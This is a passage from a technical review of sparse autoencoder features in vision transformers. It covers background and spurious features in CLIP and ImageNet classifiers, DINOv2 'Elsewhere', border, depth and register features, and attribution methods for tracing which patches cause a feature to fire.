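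Single SAE features in CLIP can identify the background of an image fairly well. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) chose the feature that best matched each background in training images of birds, then scored it on test images by the area under its precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision. The mean score was 0.83. A feature that tracked only the type of bird would score about 0.5 on the standard test images, because half the birds of each type appear on each background. The chosen features must therefore respond to the background to a large extent.

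Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, went on to suppress such features. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features at each of the 12 layers of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. At each layer, they selected every feature that met this condition on the training images:

mean strength on water backgrounds > mean strength on land backgrounds + τ

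Swapping the two backgrounds selects land features instead. The top images for the selected features show scenes of land and water. Joseph and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 and chose among them on separate validation images. They used a strict rule, which required the best overall and worst-group accuracy, and a relaxed one, which prioritised the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

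The selection doesn't fully separate backgrounds from birds. Of the 1,241 training images with water, 85% show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the 3,554 with land. A feature with strength 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird would therefore average 0.85 on water and 0.016 on land, so almost any threshold would select it as a water feature. Comparing the 184 landbirds on water with the 3,498 on land would avoid this, because both sets contain only landbirds.

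### The effect on accuracy, layer by layer

Joseph and colleagues suppressed the selected features at one layer at a time and tested CLIP on new images. They tried an SAE with a sparsity penalty, a TopK SAE, and a TopK SAE trained on Waterbirds itself. For comparison, they also suppressed random features, and neurons selected in the same way as the features.

| What they suppressed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Correct in the worst group |
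|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.81% | 22.43% | 144 of 642 |
| Selected features, layer 2, strict rule | 68.99% | 24.61% | 158 of 642 |
| Selected features, layer 5, relaxed rule | 70.07% | 36.60% | 235 of 642 |
| Random features, best result | 68.83% | 22.59% | 145 of 642 |
| Selected neurons, any layer | 68.81% | 22.43% | 144 of 642 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. These match whole numbers of birds out of 642 but not out of 2,255, so the worst group must be one of the two waterbird groups, presumably waterbirds on land.

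The strict rule gained only 14 birds. The paper's summary pairs the 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, which would be a much better result, but in the detailed results the two figures come from different SAEs. The SAE with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

The relaxed rule had a clearer effect, with 91 more birds classified correctly. This is the best of 36 combinations of layer and SAE, so it overstates the gain for someone who has to choose a combination in advance. Across all 36, though, worst-group accuracy rose in 16, fell in six and stayed the same in 14. With random features, it never changed by more than two birds. Training the SAE on Waterbirds didn't help, since most of the gains came from the ImageNet-trained SAE with a sparsity penalty.

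The neuron comparison is harder to interpret because the scores are identical at all 12 layers under both rules. This suggests that the search may have chosen thresholds that selected no neurons. If so, the result shows only that no threshold helped on the validation images, and suppressing background neurons could still have an effect.

At its best, CLIP misclassified almost two-thirds of the images in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% by training a different network to do well on every group, but their method requires a background label for every training image.

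Joseph and colleagues suggest that suppression worked best in fairly early layers because land and water are spread across the image, and later layers mix them with other features. When they suppressed features for blond hair to improve gender classification on photographs of celebrities, the best layers under the strict rule were 7 and 8. Two datasets can't establish that the best layer depends on how spread out a feature is, but the layer does affect what the Waterbirds features should be called. Early layers mostly contain features for colours, lines and textures, so a "land" feature at layer 2 may represent green or the texture of leaves, in which case suppressing it would also affect a green bird.

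### Did the suppressed features represent the background?

The rise in worst-group accuracy rules out one alternative. A feature that fires only on landbirds is silent on waterbirds, so suppressing it could not help CLIP recognize them. A feature for something that both types of bird share could do so, however. Suppose brown plumage is more common among landbirds, and CLIP treats it as evidence for "landbird". Suppressing that feature would help with brown waterbirds on any background. The other groups would show the difference:

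| Suppressed feature | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | More correct | No change | Fewer correct | No change |
| Brown plumage | More correct | More correct | Fewer correct | Fewer correct |

Joseph and colleagues report only overall and worst-group accuracy. At layer 5, the overall gain works out to 73 more birds classified correctly. The worst group gained 91, so the other three groups together had 18 fewer correct. That total is consistent with either row, because gains in one group can cancel losses in another.

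CLIP may also favour one answer regardless of the background. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports the opposite kind of error, with a CLIP model of the same size correctly classifying only 34.6% of landbirds on water. The two studies may have worded the class names differently. If CLIP predicts "landbird" too often on any background in Joseph and colleagues' set-up, suppressing almost anything that favours that answer would raise the worst group's score.

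An earlier experiment without SAEs addressed part of this problem. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) took several models, selected ten components in each that were associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each component's output with its average over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, as did average accuracy. The researchers had also rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained birds. Together with Joseph and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that these models use the background, but there is weaker evidence that any particular SAE feature represents only the background.

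### Graffiti on freight cars

Things that often appear with an object can mislead a classifier in the same way, even when they aren't part of the background. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for cases where such a thing can trigger a class on its own. One was graffiti, which often covers the freight cars in ImageNet photographs. From nine million other photographs, they collected 179 without a freight car that four classifiers all labelled "freight car". Another was the bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird". The classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

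*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how this happens inside the supervised vision transformer. For a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, Kim and colleagues kept the three most important features at each layer. The "freight car" feature in the last layer they examined took its input from the graffiti, container and wheel features in the layer before. The container and the wheel are parts of the car. Graffiti is on the car's surface, so an overlay of the graffiti feature would highlight patches of the car, and a labeller sorting features into "object" and "background" would probably choose "object".

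Kim and colleagues did this for seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified. For each class, they used one image and picked one misleading feature by hand, always from layer 9.

| Class | Feature removed | Relation to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Koala | Eucalyptus | Surroundings |
| Gondola | Houses and river | Surroundings |
| Racket | Tennis court and player | Surroundings and the person holding it |
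| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | A separate object |
| Fireboat | Water jet | Comes from the boat |
| Freight car | Graffiti | On its surface |
| Hard disc | Label | On its surface |

To measure the effect of removing these features, they used Neuhaus and colleagues' score. It is the probability that a classifier rates a random real photograph of a class higher for that class than a random photograph containing only the misleading thing. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The misleading photographs were chosen to be difficult, and at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified each one.

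| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Score for telling misleading images from real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14.6% to 9.6%, about a third. SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' own method, did slightly better, but it uses all the training images of a class to find the misleading direction. It then changes only that class's score:

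new score = old score − Σ max(a, 0)

where each a is the contribution of one misleading direction. Removing a feature at layer 9 is a less targeted change, because the feature may also contribute to other classes. A graffiti feature, for example, might help the model recognize a street scene.

The small drop in overall accuracy could still mean a large drop for the seven classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so these classes account for 350 of the 50,000 images. A drop of 0.001 is about 50 images. If all of them belonged to the seven classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by 14 percentage points. Measuring accuracy for each class, and for freight cars without graffiti, would show whether the removed features also carried information about the object. Another useful test would be to remove the wheel feature instead of the graffiti feature. If that improved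 the score just as much, the improvement would not be specific to the misleading feature.

### What suppression adds to an overlay

An overlay of the graffiti feature would look the same whether or not the classifier used it. Choi and Lim go a step further by testing the highlighted region. They hide the region where a feature fires, then show only that region, and measure how well CLIP still matches the image to the name of the class:

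necessity = match for the whole image / match with the region hidden

sufficiency = match for the region alone / match for the whole image

For each feature, the method averages two ratios separately over the images of a class, then averages the two results. Features with unusually high results count as essential to the class, and the rest count as context. A context feature that is also unusually strong in the class counts as a bias. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, so sand is identified as a bias for that class.

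This method still depends on the overlay. A feature may fire on the sand because there is a turtle elsewhere in the image, like the DINOv2 features that fire everywhere except on the object. In that case, hiding the sand tests the wrong content. Even when the feature does represent sand, the test measures the importance of the region, which Sharma's aircraft results showed can reveal little about the feature.

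Suppression changes only the feature, not the photograph, so any change in the output must come from removing what the feature contributed. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the feature, but it doesn't establish what the feature represents. If a "river" feature also carried information about the shape of a gondola, suppressing it would lower the gondola score by removing both kinds of information.

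Suppression can also miss features that the model uses. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, found a feature in a small convolutional network that fired on towers, both on churches and on old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, probably because the network could still recognize a church from its other features. Accuracy also rose slightly for chain saws, which have no obvious connection to towers. Flovik interprets this increase as evidence of a misleading association that the network had learned. But the method may have contributed, because it reduces the final layer's weights on every neuron the feature uses, and other features may share those neurons.

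None of these experiments shows how common background features are. Joseph and colleagues used background labels to find theirs, and Kim and colleagues started from classes already known to have misleading features. Choi and Lim searched more widely and found an average of 2.45 bias features per class. But that number depends heavily on their cut-off, which counted a context feature as a bias if its strength was at least one standard deviation above the average for the class. Testing a random sample of features on images with the object and the background swapped would give a better estimate.

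## DINOv2 features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 features that fire only on background patches but still depend on the object, and named them "Elsewhere" features. In photographs of rabbits, one of these features fires on the surroundings but not on the rabbit, even though the rabbit activates it. Someone looking only at an overlay of where the feature fires would wrongly conclude that a classifier using it recognizes rabbits by their background.

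### A dictionary limited to blends of real activations

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so an odd feature might come from the SAE rather than the backbone. To make their dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues restricted the directions that features can take. They collected activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images, sorted them into 128,000 clusters with k-means and kept the centre of each cluster. Every feature's direction d then had to be a weighted average of these centres:

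d = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₘcₘ

where the weights s are never negative and add up to 1. With only two centres, d would have to lie on the line between them, and with three, inside a triangle. The general name for such a region is a convex hull.

Unlike an ordinary SAE, this one can't learn a vector far outside the range of real activations. But a blend of two very different centres, such as a rabbit's ear and a brick wall, may still not resemble any real patch. In a separate test, Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between patch activations quickly leave the region where real activations lie.

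This SAE has 32,000 features, eight of which are active per vector. It covers all 261 vectors of each image, including the CLS and register tokens, so it can find features that an SAE trained only on patches would miss.

### Measuring a feature's importance for a task

To find out which features matter for a task, Fel and colleagues used a linear readout, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If w holds the weights for the class "rabbit", and the SAE rebuilds the activation x from its features, then

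score for "rabbit" = w · x ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

Each feature therefore adds its strength times a fixed weight. Its importance is the average of that contribution:

importance of feature i = (average of zᵢ) × (w · dᵢ)

A feature with an average strength of 0.5 and a weight of 2 has an importance of 1. One with an average strength of 0.1 needs a weight of 10 to have the same importance.

Averaging over patches gives more importance to features that cover a large area. Suppose a rabbit fills 40 of 256 patches. A feature with strength 1 on the rabbit and zero elsewhere averages 0.16, while a feature with strength 1 on only the other 216 patches averages 0.84. If their weights are equal, the second is more than five times as important. This reflects how the classifier works, since it uses the average of the patch vectors, together with the CLS token, and so evidence for a rabbit counts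 equally wherever it is in the grid.

Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation (labelling every patch) or depth estimation, and the three tasks often shared few important features.

### Where the feature fires and what activates it

For rabbits, foxes and cats, an Elsewhere feature is among the three most important features for the class. Its overlay covers much of the surroundings and leaves the animal blank. To find what activates it, Fel and colleagues used a masking method called RISE:

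1. Black out random parts of the photograph.
2. Run the result through DINOv2 and the SAE, and record the feature's strength.
3. Repeat with other random masks, for 8,000 runs in total.
4. For each location, average the strengths from the runs that left it visible.

If the feature averages 0.9 when the rabbit's head is visible and 0.5 when a certain patch of grass is visible, the head gets the higher score. In the published examples, the animal scores highest even though the feature fires on the area around it, so the masking map is nearly the opposite of the overlay.

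This is possible because attention carries information about the rabbit into the surrounding patches. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence helps the model classify the animal when something partly covers it, but they don't test this. Other vision transformers also have features that fire away from their cause. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes one labelled "Despair" that peaks on a background patch, although the evidence for it is spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

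The masking result is evidence against a plain background feature, the kind sought in the Waterbirds experiments. A feature for grass should depend mainly on whether the grass is visible. Fel and colleagues describe the feature as falling to zero without the rabbit, but the maps don't establish this because they only rank locations by influence. A direct test would remove the rabbit, fill the gap with a realistic background and measure the feature again.

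### Three classes and several possible explanations

The paper illustrates Elsewhere features with three mammal classes: rabbits, foxes and cats. It describes the pattern as common across ImageNet but gives no count. In a blog post, Fel and colleagues go further and say that each class tends to have one dominant feature on the object and another everywhere else. Three examples out of 1,000 classes are too few to support that, and all three are compact objects with clear surroundings. Other ImageNet classes, such as "valley" and "seashore", can fill the whole frame, which leaves little room for an Elsewhere feature.

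It's also unclear how specific the features are. One might respond to a rabbit elsewhere in the image, or to any prominent object elsewhere in the image. A few edits to a photograph of a rabbit on grass would separate these possibilities:

| What the feature represents | Rabbit removed, grass painted in | Rabbit replaced with a fox | Grass replaced with sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Fires | Fires | Silent |
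| Any prominent object elsewhere | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| A rabbit elsewhere | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Fel and colleagues interpret the features as a kind of negation, meaning that the object exists but this patch is not the object. In the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference, they are more cautious and also allow that the features may be evidence of the object spread over other patches. In that case, a background patch would contain the information that there is a rabbit in the image, but not whether the patch itself is part of the rabbit.

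The blank area over the animal seems to suggest that the feature means "not the rabbit", but it could also arise because the SAE keeps only about eight features per vector. On a rabbit patch, those may all be features for fur, ears and the rabbit itself. A weaker feature for "rabbit in this image" would then be set to zero there, even if the backbone's activation still contained that information. Checking the encoder's values before it discards the smaller ones would test this explanation.

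### A similar feature in DINOv3

*From Activation to Intervention* reports a similar feature in DINOv3, using an SAE with 16,384 features trained on bird photographs. The researchers traced features of the CLS token back to the patch features that support them. They multiplied each patch feature's strength by its effect on the CLS feature, then summed the absolute values over the most influential patches. For one CLS feature, the top patch feature scored 79.14 and the next scored 24.86. The same top patch feature also ranked first for the other two CLS features they examined this way.

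They identify it as an Elsewhere feature, although it is still active on the bird, only more weakly than around it. The bird looks blank because the overlay's colours are scaled for each image. For example, a colour scale running from the lowest value to the highest would show nothing on the bird if the feature's strength were 300 there and 600 around it.

This fits the idea that the evidence is spread across the whole image better than it fits strict negation. It also fits the idea that the SAE's limit on active features creates the blank area, because this SAE allows an average of 32 per patch instead of eight. But the backbone and the photographs also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit.

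The most distinctive property of an Elsewhere feature is that it disappears when the object is absent. The bird photographs can't confirm this property either, because the dataset is for identifying bird species and all its photographs show birds. The feature could be a general background feature. When the researchers changed its strength and turned the activations back into an image, almost the entire picture changed, which either kind of feature might cause.

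There is fairly good evidence that some DINOv2 features fire around an object and depend on it. There is much less evidence that these features represent negation, or that most classes have such a feature.

### Features for object borders

For segmentation, Fel and colleagues trained a readout on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes that Beattie and colleagues also used. The 50 most important features all fire along the borders of objects, including animals' ears and limbs, the edges of towers, rooflines and the spines of sea urchins. Averaging lowers the importance scores of these features because borders cover few patches, so their high ranking is more notable than that of the Elsewhere features.

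The border features also have unusually similar directions, and a few dimensions capture most of the variation among them. This suggests that DINOv2 has a general way of representing borders, instead of a separate one for each kind of object.

A border feature could easily be mistaken for a part feature. If its top images all showed the edges of ears, "ear" would be the natural label. On a small object, it can also look like a feature for the whole object. A 3-by-3-patch object has 8 of its 9 patches on the border, while an 8-by-8 object has 28 of 64. Large objects are therefore better for telling border features from whole-object features.

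The conference paper's summary says segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors, but the top 50 features are only 0.16% of the dictionary, and the readout also has to label patches in the middle of a wall or the sky. The ranking doesn't conflict with the whole-object features that Beattie and colleagues found, because they looked for the features that best matched each class rather than those that contributed most to a readout.

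### Depth cues

DINOv2 had no depth measurements in its training, but a simple readout can estimate depth from its activations. Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important features for this task and measured how they responded to five edits of the image. These were a local median filter, which suppresses shadows; an overall blur; a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes in brightness; an edge enhancement; and a geometric warp, which distorts perspective. The features formed three main groups:

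| Family | What activates it | Edits it is most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Converging lines | Warping and high-pass filtering |
| Shadow | Cast shadows and soft changes in light | Median filtering |
| Change in texture | Transitions between detailed and smooth areas | Blurring and median filtering |

Features in the texture family respond to a change in detail rather than to a particular material. For example, if a photograph shows a lawn that is sharp in the foreground and blurred in the distance, such a feature could fire where the sharpness changes. The patches where it fires would all contain grass, so someone might label the feature "grass" and miss what its map has in common with a feature map of a blurred street.

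The division into families is approximate because many of the features respond to a mixture of edits, and median filtering affects two of the three groups. The perspective family has some independent support, since Kim and colleagues found features for vanishing points in the middle layers of their backbones.

### Position features and register-only features

To find features that favour certain places in the grid, Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's average strength at each of the 261 vectors, over 1.4 million images. They call these 261 averages the feature's footprint. They measured how widely the footprint spreads by its entropy, calculated like label entropy (with natural logarithms) but using each vector's share of the total strength instead of each class's. A feature that is equally strong at all 261 vectors has an entropy of 5.56. One that fires equally along a single column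 of 16 patches has an entropy of 2.77, and one that fires equally on only the four register tokens has an entropy of 1.39.

Most features have high entropy and are not strongly tied to one position. Some exceptions fire only on the left or only at the bottom. Three position features, for the left, right and bottom of the frame, are weakly active throughout the dataset, so showing their strongest examples could make them look more selective than they are.

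These features mark broad areas rather than single patches, which matches how DINOv2 stores position in its later layers. A linear model can identify a patch's exact position up to layer 8, but its accuracy then drops sharply. By the last layers, the remaining position information has shrunk to about two dimensions, similar to horizontal and vertical coordinates.

Features can also combine position with content. One feature responds to a person on the left and another to a person on the right, and their directions are almost exactly opposite. Because a feature's strength can't be negative, the SAE needs two features to represent both opposites. Other opposite pairs distinguish white shirts from black ones and vertical lines from horizontal ones.

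Hundreds of features fire only on register tokens, and only one fires exclusively on the CLS token. The CLS feature is active in every image and probably just identifies the token. The register features seem to track properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, wide-angle distortion or rippled light from water. These register features don't fire on any patch, so a patch overlay can't show them.

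Fel and colleagues interpret the register features from example images. Photographs with motion blur often show sports or vehicles, so a "blur" feature could partly represent those subjects. Adding blur to sharp photographs of other subjects would be a simple way to check this.

### Bright spots on plain background

Darcet and colleagues found that the unusually long outlier vectors in backbones without register tokens hold information about the whole image. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a partly different conclusion. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they propose that these outliers act as a "texture sink", which collects information about texture and background structure.

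They studied layer 8 of DINOv2's small model, with and without registers. In the version without registers, they treated the longest 2.37% of patch vectors as outliers, or about six patches in a grid of 256. They trained separate SAEs on the outliers and on the register tokens, then had the vision-language model Gemma 3 describe the nine strongest patches for each feature. It described mostly texture and background for the outlier features, and higher-level content for the register features.

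Outliers tend to lie in plain background, so a label that describes the patches underneath them will mention background whatever the vectors contain. Varma and colleagues found similar groupings after mapping the activations into CLIP's space, which gives the labels some independent support, but they don't measure how much texture information the vectors hold. Darcet and colleagues used classifiers to test the vectors' contents directly.

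The small model may not have the same kind of outliers. Earlier work found them in larger versions of DINOv2, and a rule that always takes the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors will select some patches in any model, whether or not it has outliers.

Varma and colleagues also set five features to zero at a time and measured how much the direction of the final patch vectors changed, using cosine similarity:

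| Vectors used to train the SAE | Drop after removing the five most active features | Drop after removing the five least active features |
|---|---|---|
| Register tokens | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outlier patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All vectors, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All vectors, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the drop in similarity is weak evidence of what those features represent, despite the apparently large difference between registers and outliers. Varma and colleagues attribute the drop to a general breakdown of the register tokens. Replacing one register with its average value hardly changed similarity, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50.

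Poor reconstruction may also contribute. The SAEs trained only on registers or outliers produced reconstructions with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original vectors. The described procedure feeds the decoded vector back into the model without adding back the reconstruction error, a step that Stevens and colleagues included. Passing the registers through the SAE could therefore disrupt the model before any feature is set to zero.

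The two studies of register features also disagree about what those features represent. Fel and colleagues found mostly lighting, blur and style, while Varma and colleagues found semantic categories. The studies used different model sizes and SAEs, which may explain the disagreement. The labelling may also contribute, because Varma and colleagues describe features from image patches, and register tokens have no patches of their own.

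An isolated bright spot on blank sky in an overlay is weak evidence of a sky feature, because the length of an outlier vector can be enough to cause it. Suppose a feature's detector gives 0.5 at an ordinary sky patch and its offset is −1. The total is −0.5, so the feature doesn't fire. If a nearby outlier points in the same direction but is ten times longer, the detector gives 5 and the feature fires at strength 4. Dividing all the activations by one overall number, as Varma and colleagues do, still leaves the outlier ten times longer.

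Comparing the length of the vector at the bright spot with the lengths of its neighbours would show whether it is an outlier. If it is, hiding the main object and then the patch of sky would help show which one the feature depends on. Outliers are unlikely to explain the Elsewhere features in DINOv2, because Fel and colleagues used a model with registers and the features cover broad areas instead of a few isolated patches.

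## Tracing which patches cause a feature to fire

An overlay shows where a feature fires, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image, as it is for DINOv2's Elsewhere features. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Sangyu Han and colleagues traced a feature's activation back to the patches that contributed to it. For about 14% of the features they inspected near the end of a CLIP model, those patches were in a different place from the ones an overlay would highlight. This mismatch was rare in early layers.

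### How attention spreads content between patches

At each layer, attention adds a weighted sum of all the vectors to each patch's own vector. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, write a simplified version of this update for patch i:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + a_C h_C + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h_C is the CLS token's vector, and the weights a add up to 1. The equation leaves out the learned matrices that a real transformer applies to the vectors before adding them. Every weight is above zero, so every patch receives at least a little from every other patch at every layer.

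These additions accumulate. If other vectors supplied 10% of a patch's vector at each layer, the patch's original content would make up only 0.9²², or about 10%, of its vector after 22 layers.

The content also comes from further away in deeper layers. Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *FlowCut* that, in the image encoder of a vision-language model, patches in early layers attend mainly to their neighbours and the CLS token, while patches in deep layers attend to distant patches. They infer that the CLS token acts as a relay, collecting information from the whole image and passing it to individual patches.

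Ma and colleagues tested this route by limiting patches' attention to the CLS token. They focused on background patches that receive unusually strong attention from the CLS token in the last layer. In a large DINOv2 model without registers, these patches gave about 40% of their attention to the CLS token at layer 15, before their vectors became unusually long. Blocking this attention at every layer made the vectors 76% shorter. In a CLIP model with the same architecture as Han and colleagues' model, such patches attended heavily to the CLS token from layer 8 on, but blocking this attention shortened their vectors by only 18%. The CLS token therefore probably explains less of the vectors' length in CLIP.

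Even ordinary patches carry information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify an image's ImageNet class 65.8% of the time from one randomly chosen ordinary patch vector in a DINOv2 model's output, compared with 86.0% from the CLS token. Some of the random patches must have been on the object itself, so information brought in from other patches by attention doesn't account for all of that accuracy.

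### The effective receptive field

Han and colleagues call their method CaFE, short for Causal Feature Explanation. It takes a feature's strength at one patch, such as the patch where it peaks, and scores every patch of the input image by its contribution to that strength. These scores form the feature's effective receptive field (ERF):

ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p ∈ I}

In the formula, I is the image, p is one of its patches, zₖ is the strength of feature k, and A is the contribution of patch p to zₖ. The formula pairs each patch with its contribution, which gives a second heatmap to compare with the activation map.

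The formula allows any method of calculating A. Han and colleagues mainly use the method from Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, which works backwards from the output and divides a quantity called relevance among the inputs to each operation. For a weighted sum, each input's share is proportional to what it added:

relevance of input i = relevance of the sum × wᵢxᵢ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

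For an SAE feature, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start with the feature's strength at the chosen patch as the total relevance.
2. Pass it back through the SAE's encoder. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the patch activation, so each number gets a share by the rule above.
3. At each transformer layer, divide the relevance between the patch's old vector and the update that the layer added to it.
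4. Divide the attention update's share among the vectors that supplied it. Each of them supplied an attention weight multiplied by some content, so give half of its share to the weight and half to the content.
5. Send the content's half to the patch that the content came from. Send the weight's half to the two patches whose comparison set the weight.
6. Continue back to the input image, then combine the numbers for each patch into one score.

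Relevance passes unchanged through ReLU and the steps that rescale vectors. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part absorbed by offsets and by the softmax function, which turns comparisons between patches into attention weights.

Suppose a feature has strength 9 on a patch of floor after a single attention layer. The floor's own vector supplied 1, content from some pills supplied 6 and content from a face supplied 2. Ignoring what the softmax absorbs, the relevance would be:

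| Patch | Supplied to the feature | Relevance as content | Relevance from attention weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pills | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Face | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The pills score highest, although the feature fires on the floor. The floor scores higher than the face because both comparisons that set the attention weights involved the floor. The method can therefore overstate how much the content of the patch where a feature fires contributes to the firing.

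A patch with a high score may have strongly suppressed the feature instead of helping to activate it. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the same group describes combining each patch's numbers by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the patch strengthened or weakened the feature.

### Despair, roaring faces and the number three

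The group's main example is the "despair" feature, which activates most strongly on bare floor, while its ERF highlights spilled pills. Han and colleagues report that this feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. They also report that the "roaring face" feature fires only when eyes and a nose appear along with an open mouth, though it could be mistaken for an open-mouth detector.

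An ERF can show that several things contributed to a feature, but not that the feature needs all of them. Suppose the despair feature has strength 4, and the pills and the face each get a relevance of 2. AttnLRP would give this same split whether the model added two contributions (2 + 2) or multiplied them (2 × 2). But removing the pills would leave a strength of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Painting out the pills and the face separately would test whether the feature needs both.

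*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* describes a feature at layer 22 whose strongest patches seem to be in arbitrary places. Its ERFs highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers labelled it "three". The images have no shape, material or object in common, but testing the feature on pictures of two and four objects would show whether it distinguishes three from any small group.

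At layer 20, a feature's strongest patches come from scenes with armoured knights, so it could represent the armour or something around it. The ERF is concentrated on the metal, which supports the label "knight armour". The researchers also used ERFs to interpret features on the CLS token, which have no activation map. One of these depends on green regions across the whole image. The same approach could help show whether Olson and colleagues' warship feature depends on the ships or the sea.

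### Adding patches to a blank image

Han and colleagues checked the scores with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. They compared the ERF's ranking of patches with the ranking from the feature's activation map, and summarised each result by the area under the recovery curve.

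For example, suppose an image has four patches and a feature has strength 4 when all of them are present. If adding the patches in one order gives strengths of 2, 4, 4 and 4, the average is 3.5, or 88% of full strength. Another order might give 0, 0, 2 and 4, which average 1.5, or 38%. The first order scores higher because it starts with the patches that activate the feature.

The ERF order did better than the activation order across the layers, with a modest improvement even for features that fire in the same place as their cause. In a later paper, the group says, a little more cautiously, that ERFs "generally" outperform activation ranking. These results are good evidence that activation maps often miss some of the patches that matter. Sharma's blur tests, by contrast, mostly changed the area around a feature's peak, so they could easily miss a distant cause.

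The test measures whether the top patches are enough to activate the feature, not whether they are necessary. It also shows the model unnatural images, with only a few patches on a blank background. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this problem with insertion tests on image classifiers, using 11 kinds of background, including solid colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the model's normal data. A method could therefore score well by finding patches that quickly bring the image closer to that data.

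No blank is completely neutral either. Most of those Picard and colleagues tried made the classifier confidently predict some class. In a reverse test that removes pixels in order of importance, the ranking of methods changed with the blank. Their experiments tested explanations of class scores rather than SAE features, so the 80% figure may not carry over to CaFE. Repeating the insertion test with several blanks, and with realistic backgrounds filled in around the patches, would show whether ERFs keep their advantage.

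### Disagreement between attribution methods

Han and colleagues also calculated ERFs in three other ways:

- **Gradients** measure how much a tiny change to each patch would alter the feature's strength.
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up such measurements while the image changes gradually from a blank to the original.
- **KernelSHAP** hides many combinations of patches and estimates each patch's contribution from the results.

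According to the later paper, AttnLRP did best in the insertion test and Integrated Gradients was close behind. The gap was much larger when Achtibat and colleagues explained the class scores of a vision transformer. They removed patches from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP 4.71 and Integrated Gradients 1.54. So the ranking below AttnLRP may depend on the test and on what the method explains.

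AttnLRP can also give different relevance scores for two models that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, then 2, 3 and 4 receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. But setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in either order.

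You et al. then trained a small attention network on handwritten digits and wrote its calculations in two equivalent ways. The correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP scores was 0.79. The scores had almost no correlation with the effect of removing each pixel (0.07 and −0.07 for the two versions).

In BERT, a language model, AttnLRP had mixed results against CP-LRP, a simpler method that sends no relevance through the attention weights. On one set of short texts, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of removing each word, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. But in a test that removed words in order of importance, AttnLRP scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. Vision transformers may behave differently, but success in an insertion test doesn't guarantee that a patch's score matches the effect of removing that patch alone.

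Other tests have problems too. *HiLRP* (2026) compares 15 attribution methods and finds that Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of their accuracy, can't distinguish between the methods on modern vision transformers.

Han and colleagues' group has since changed what CaFE stands for to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, and states in the later paper that it doesn't claim formal causal identification for the framework. An ERF is therefore best treated as an estimate of which patches to edit first. For the despair image, that means painting out the pills before the floor.

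### How common non-local features are

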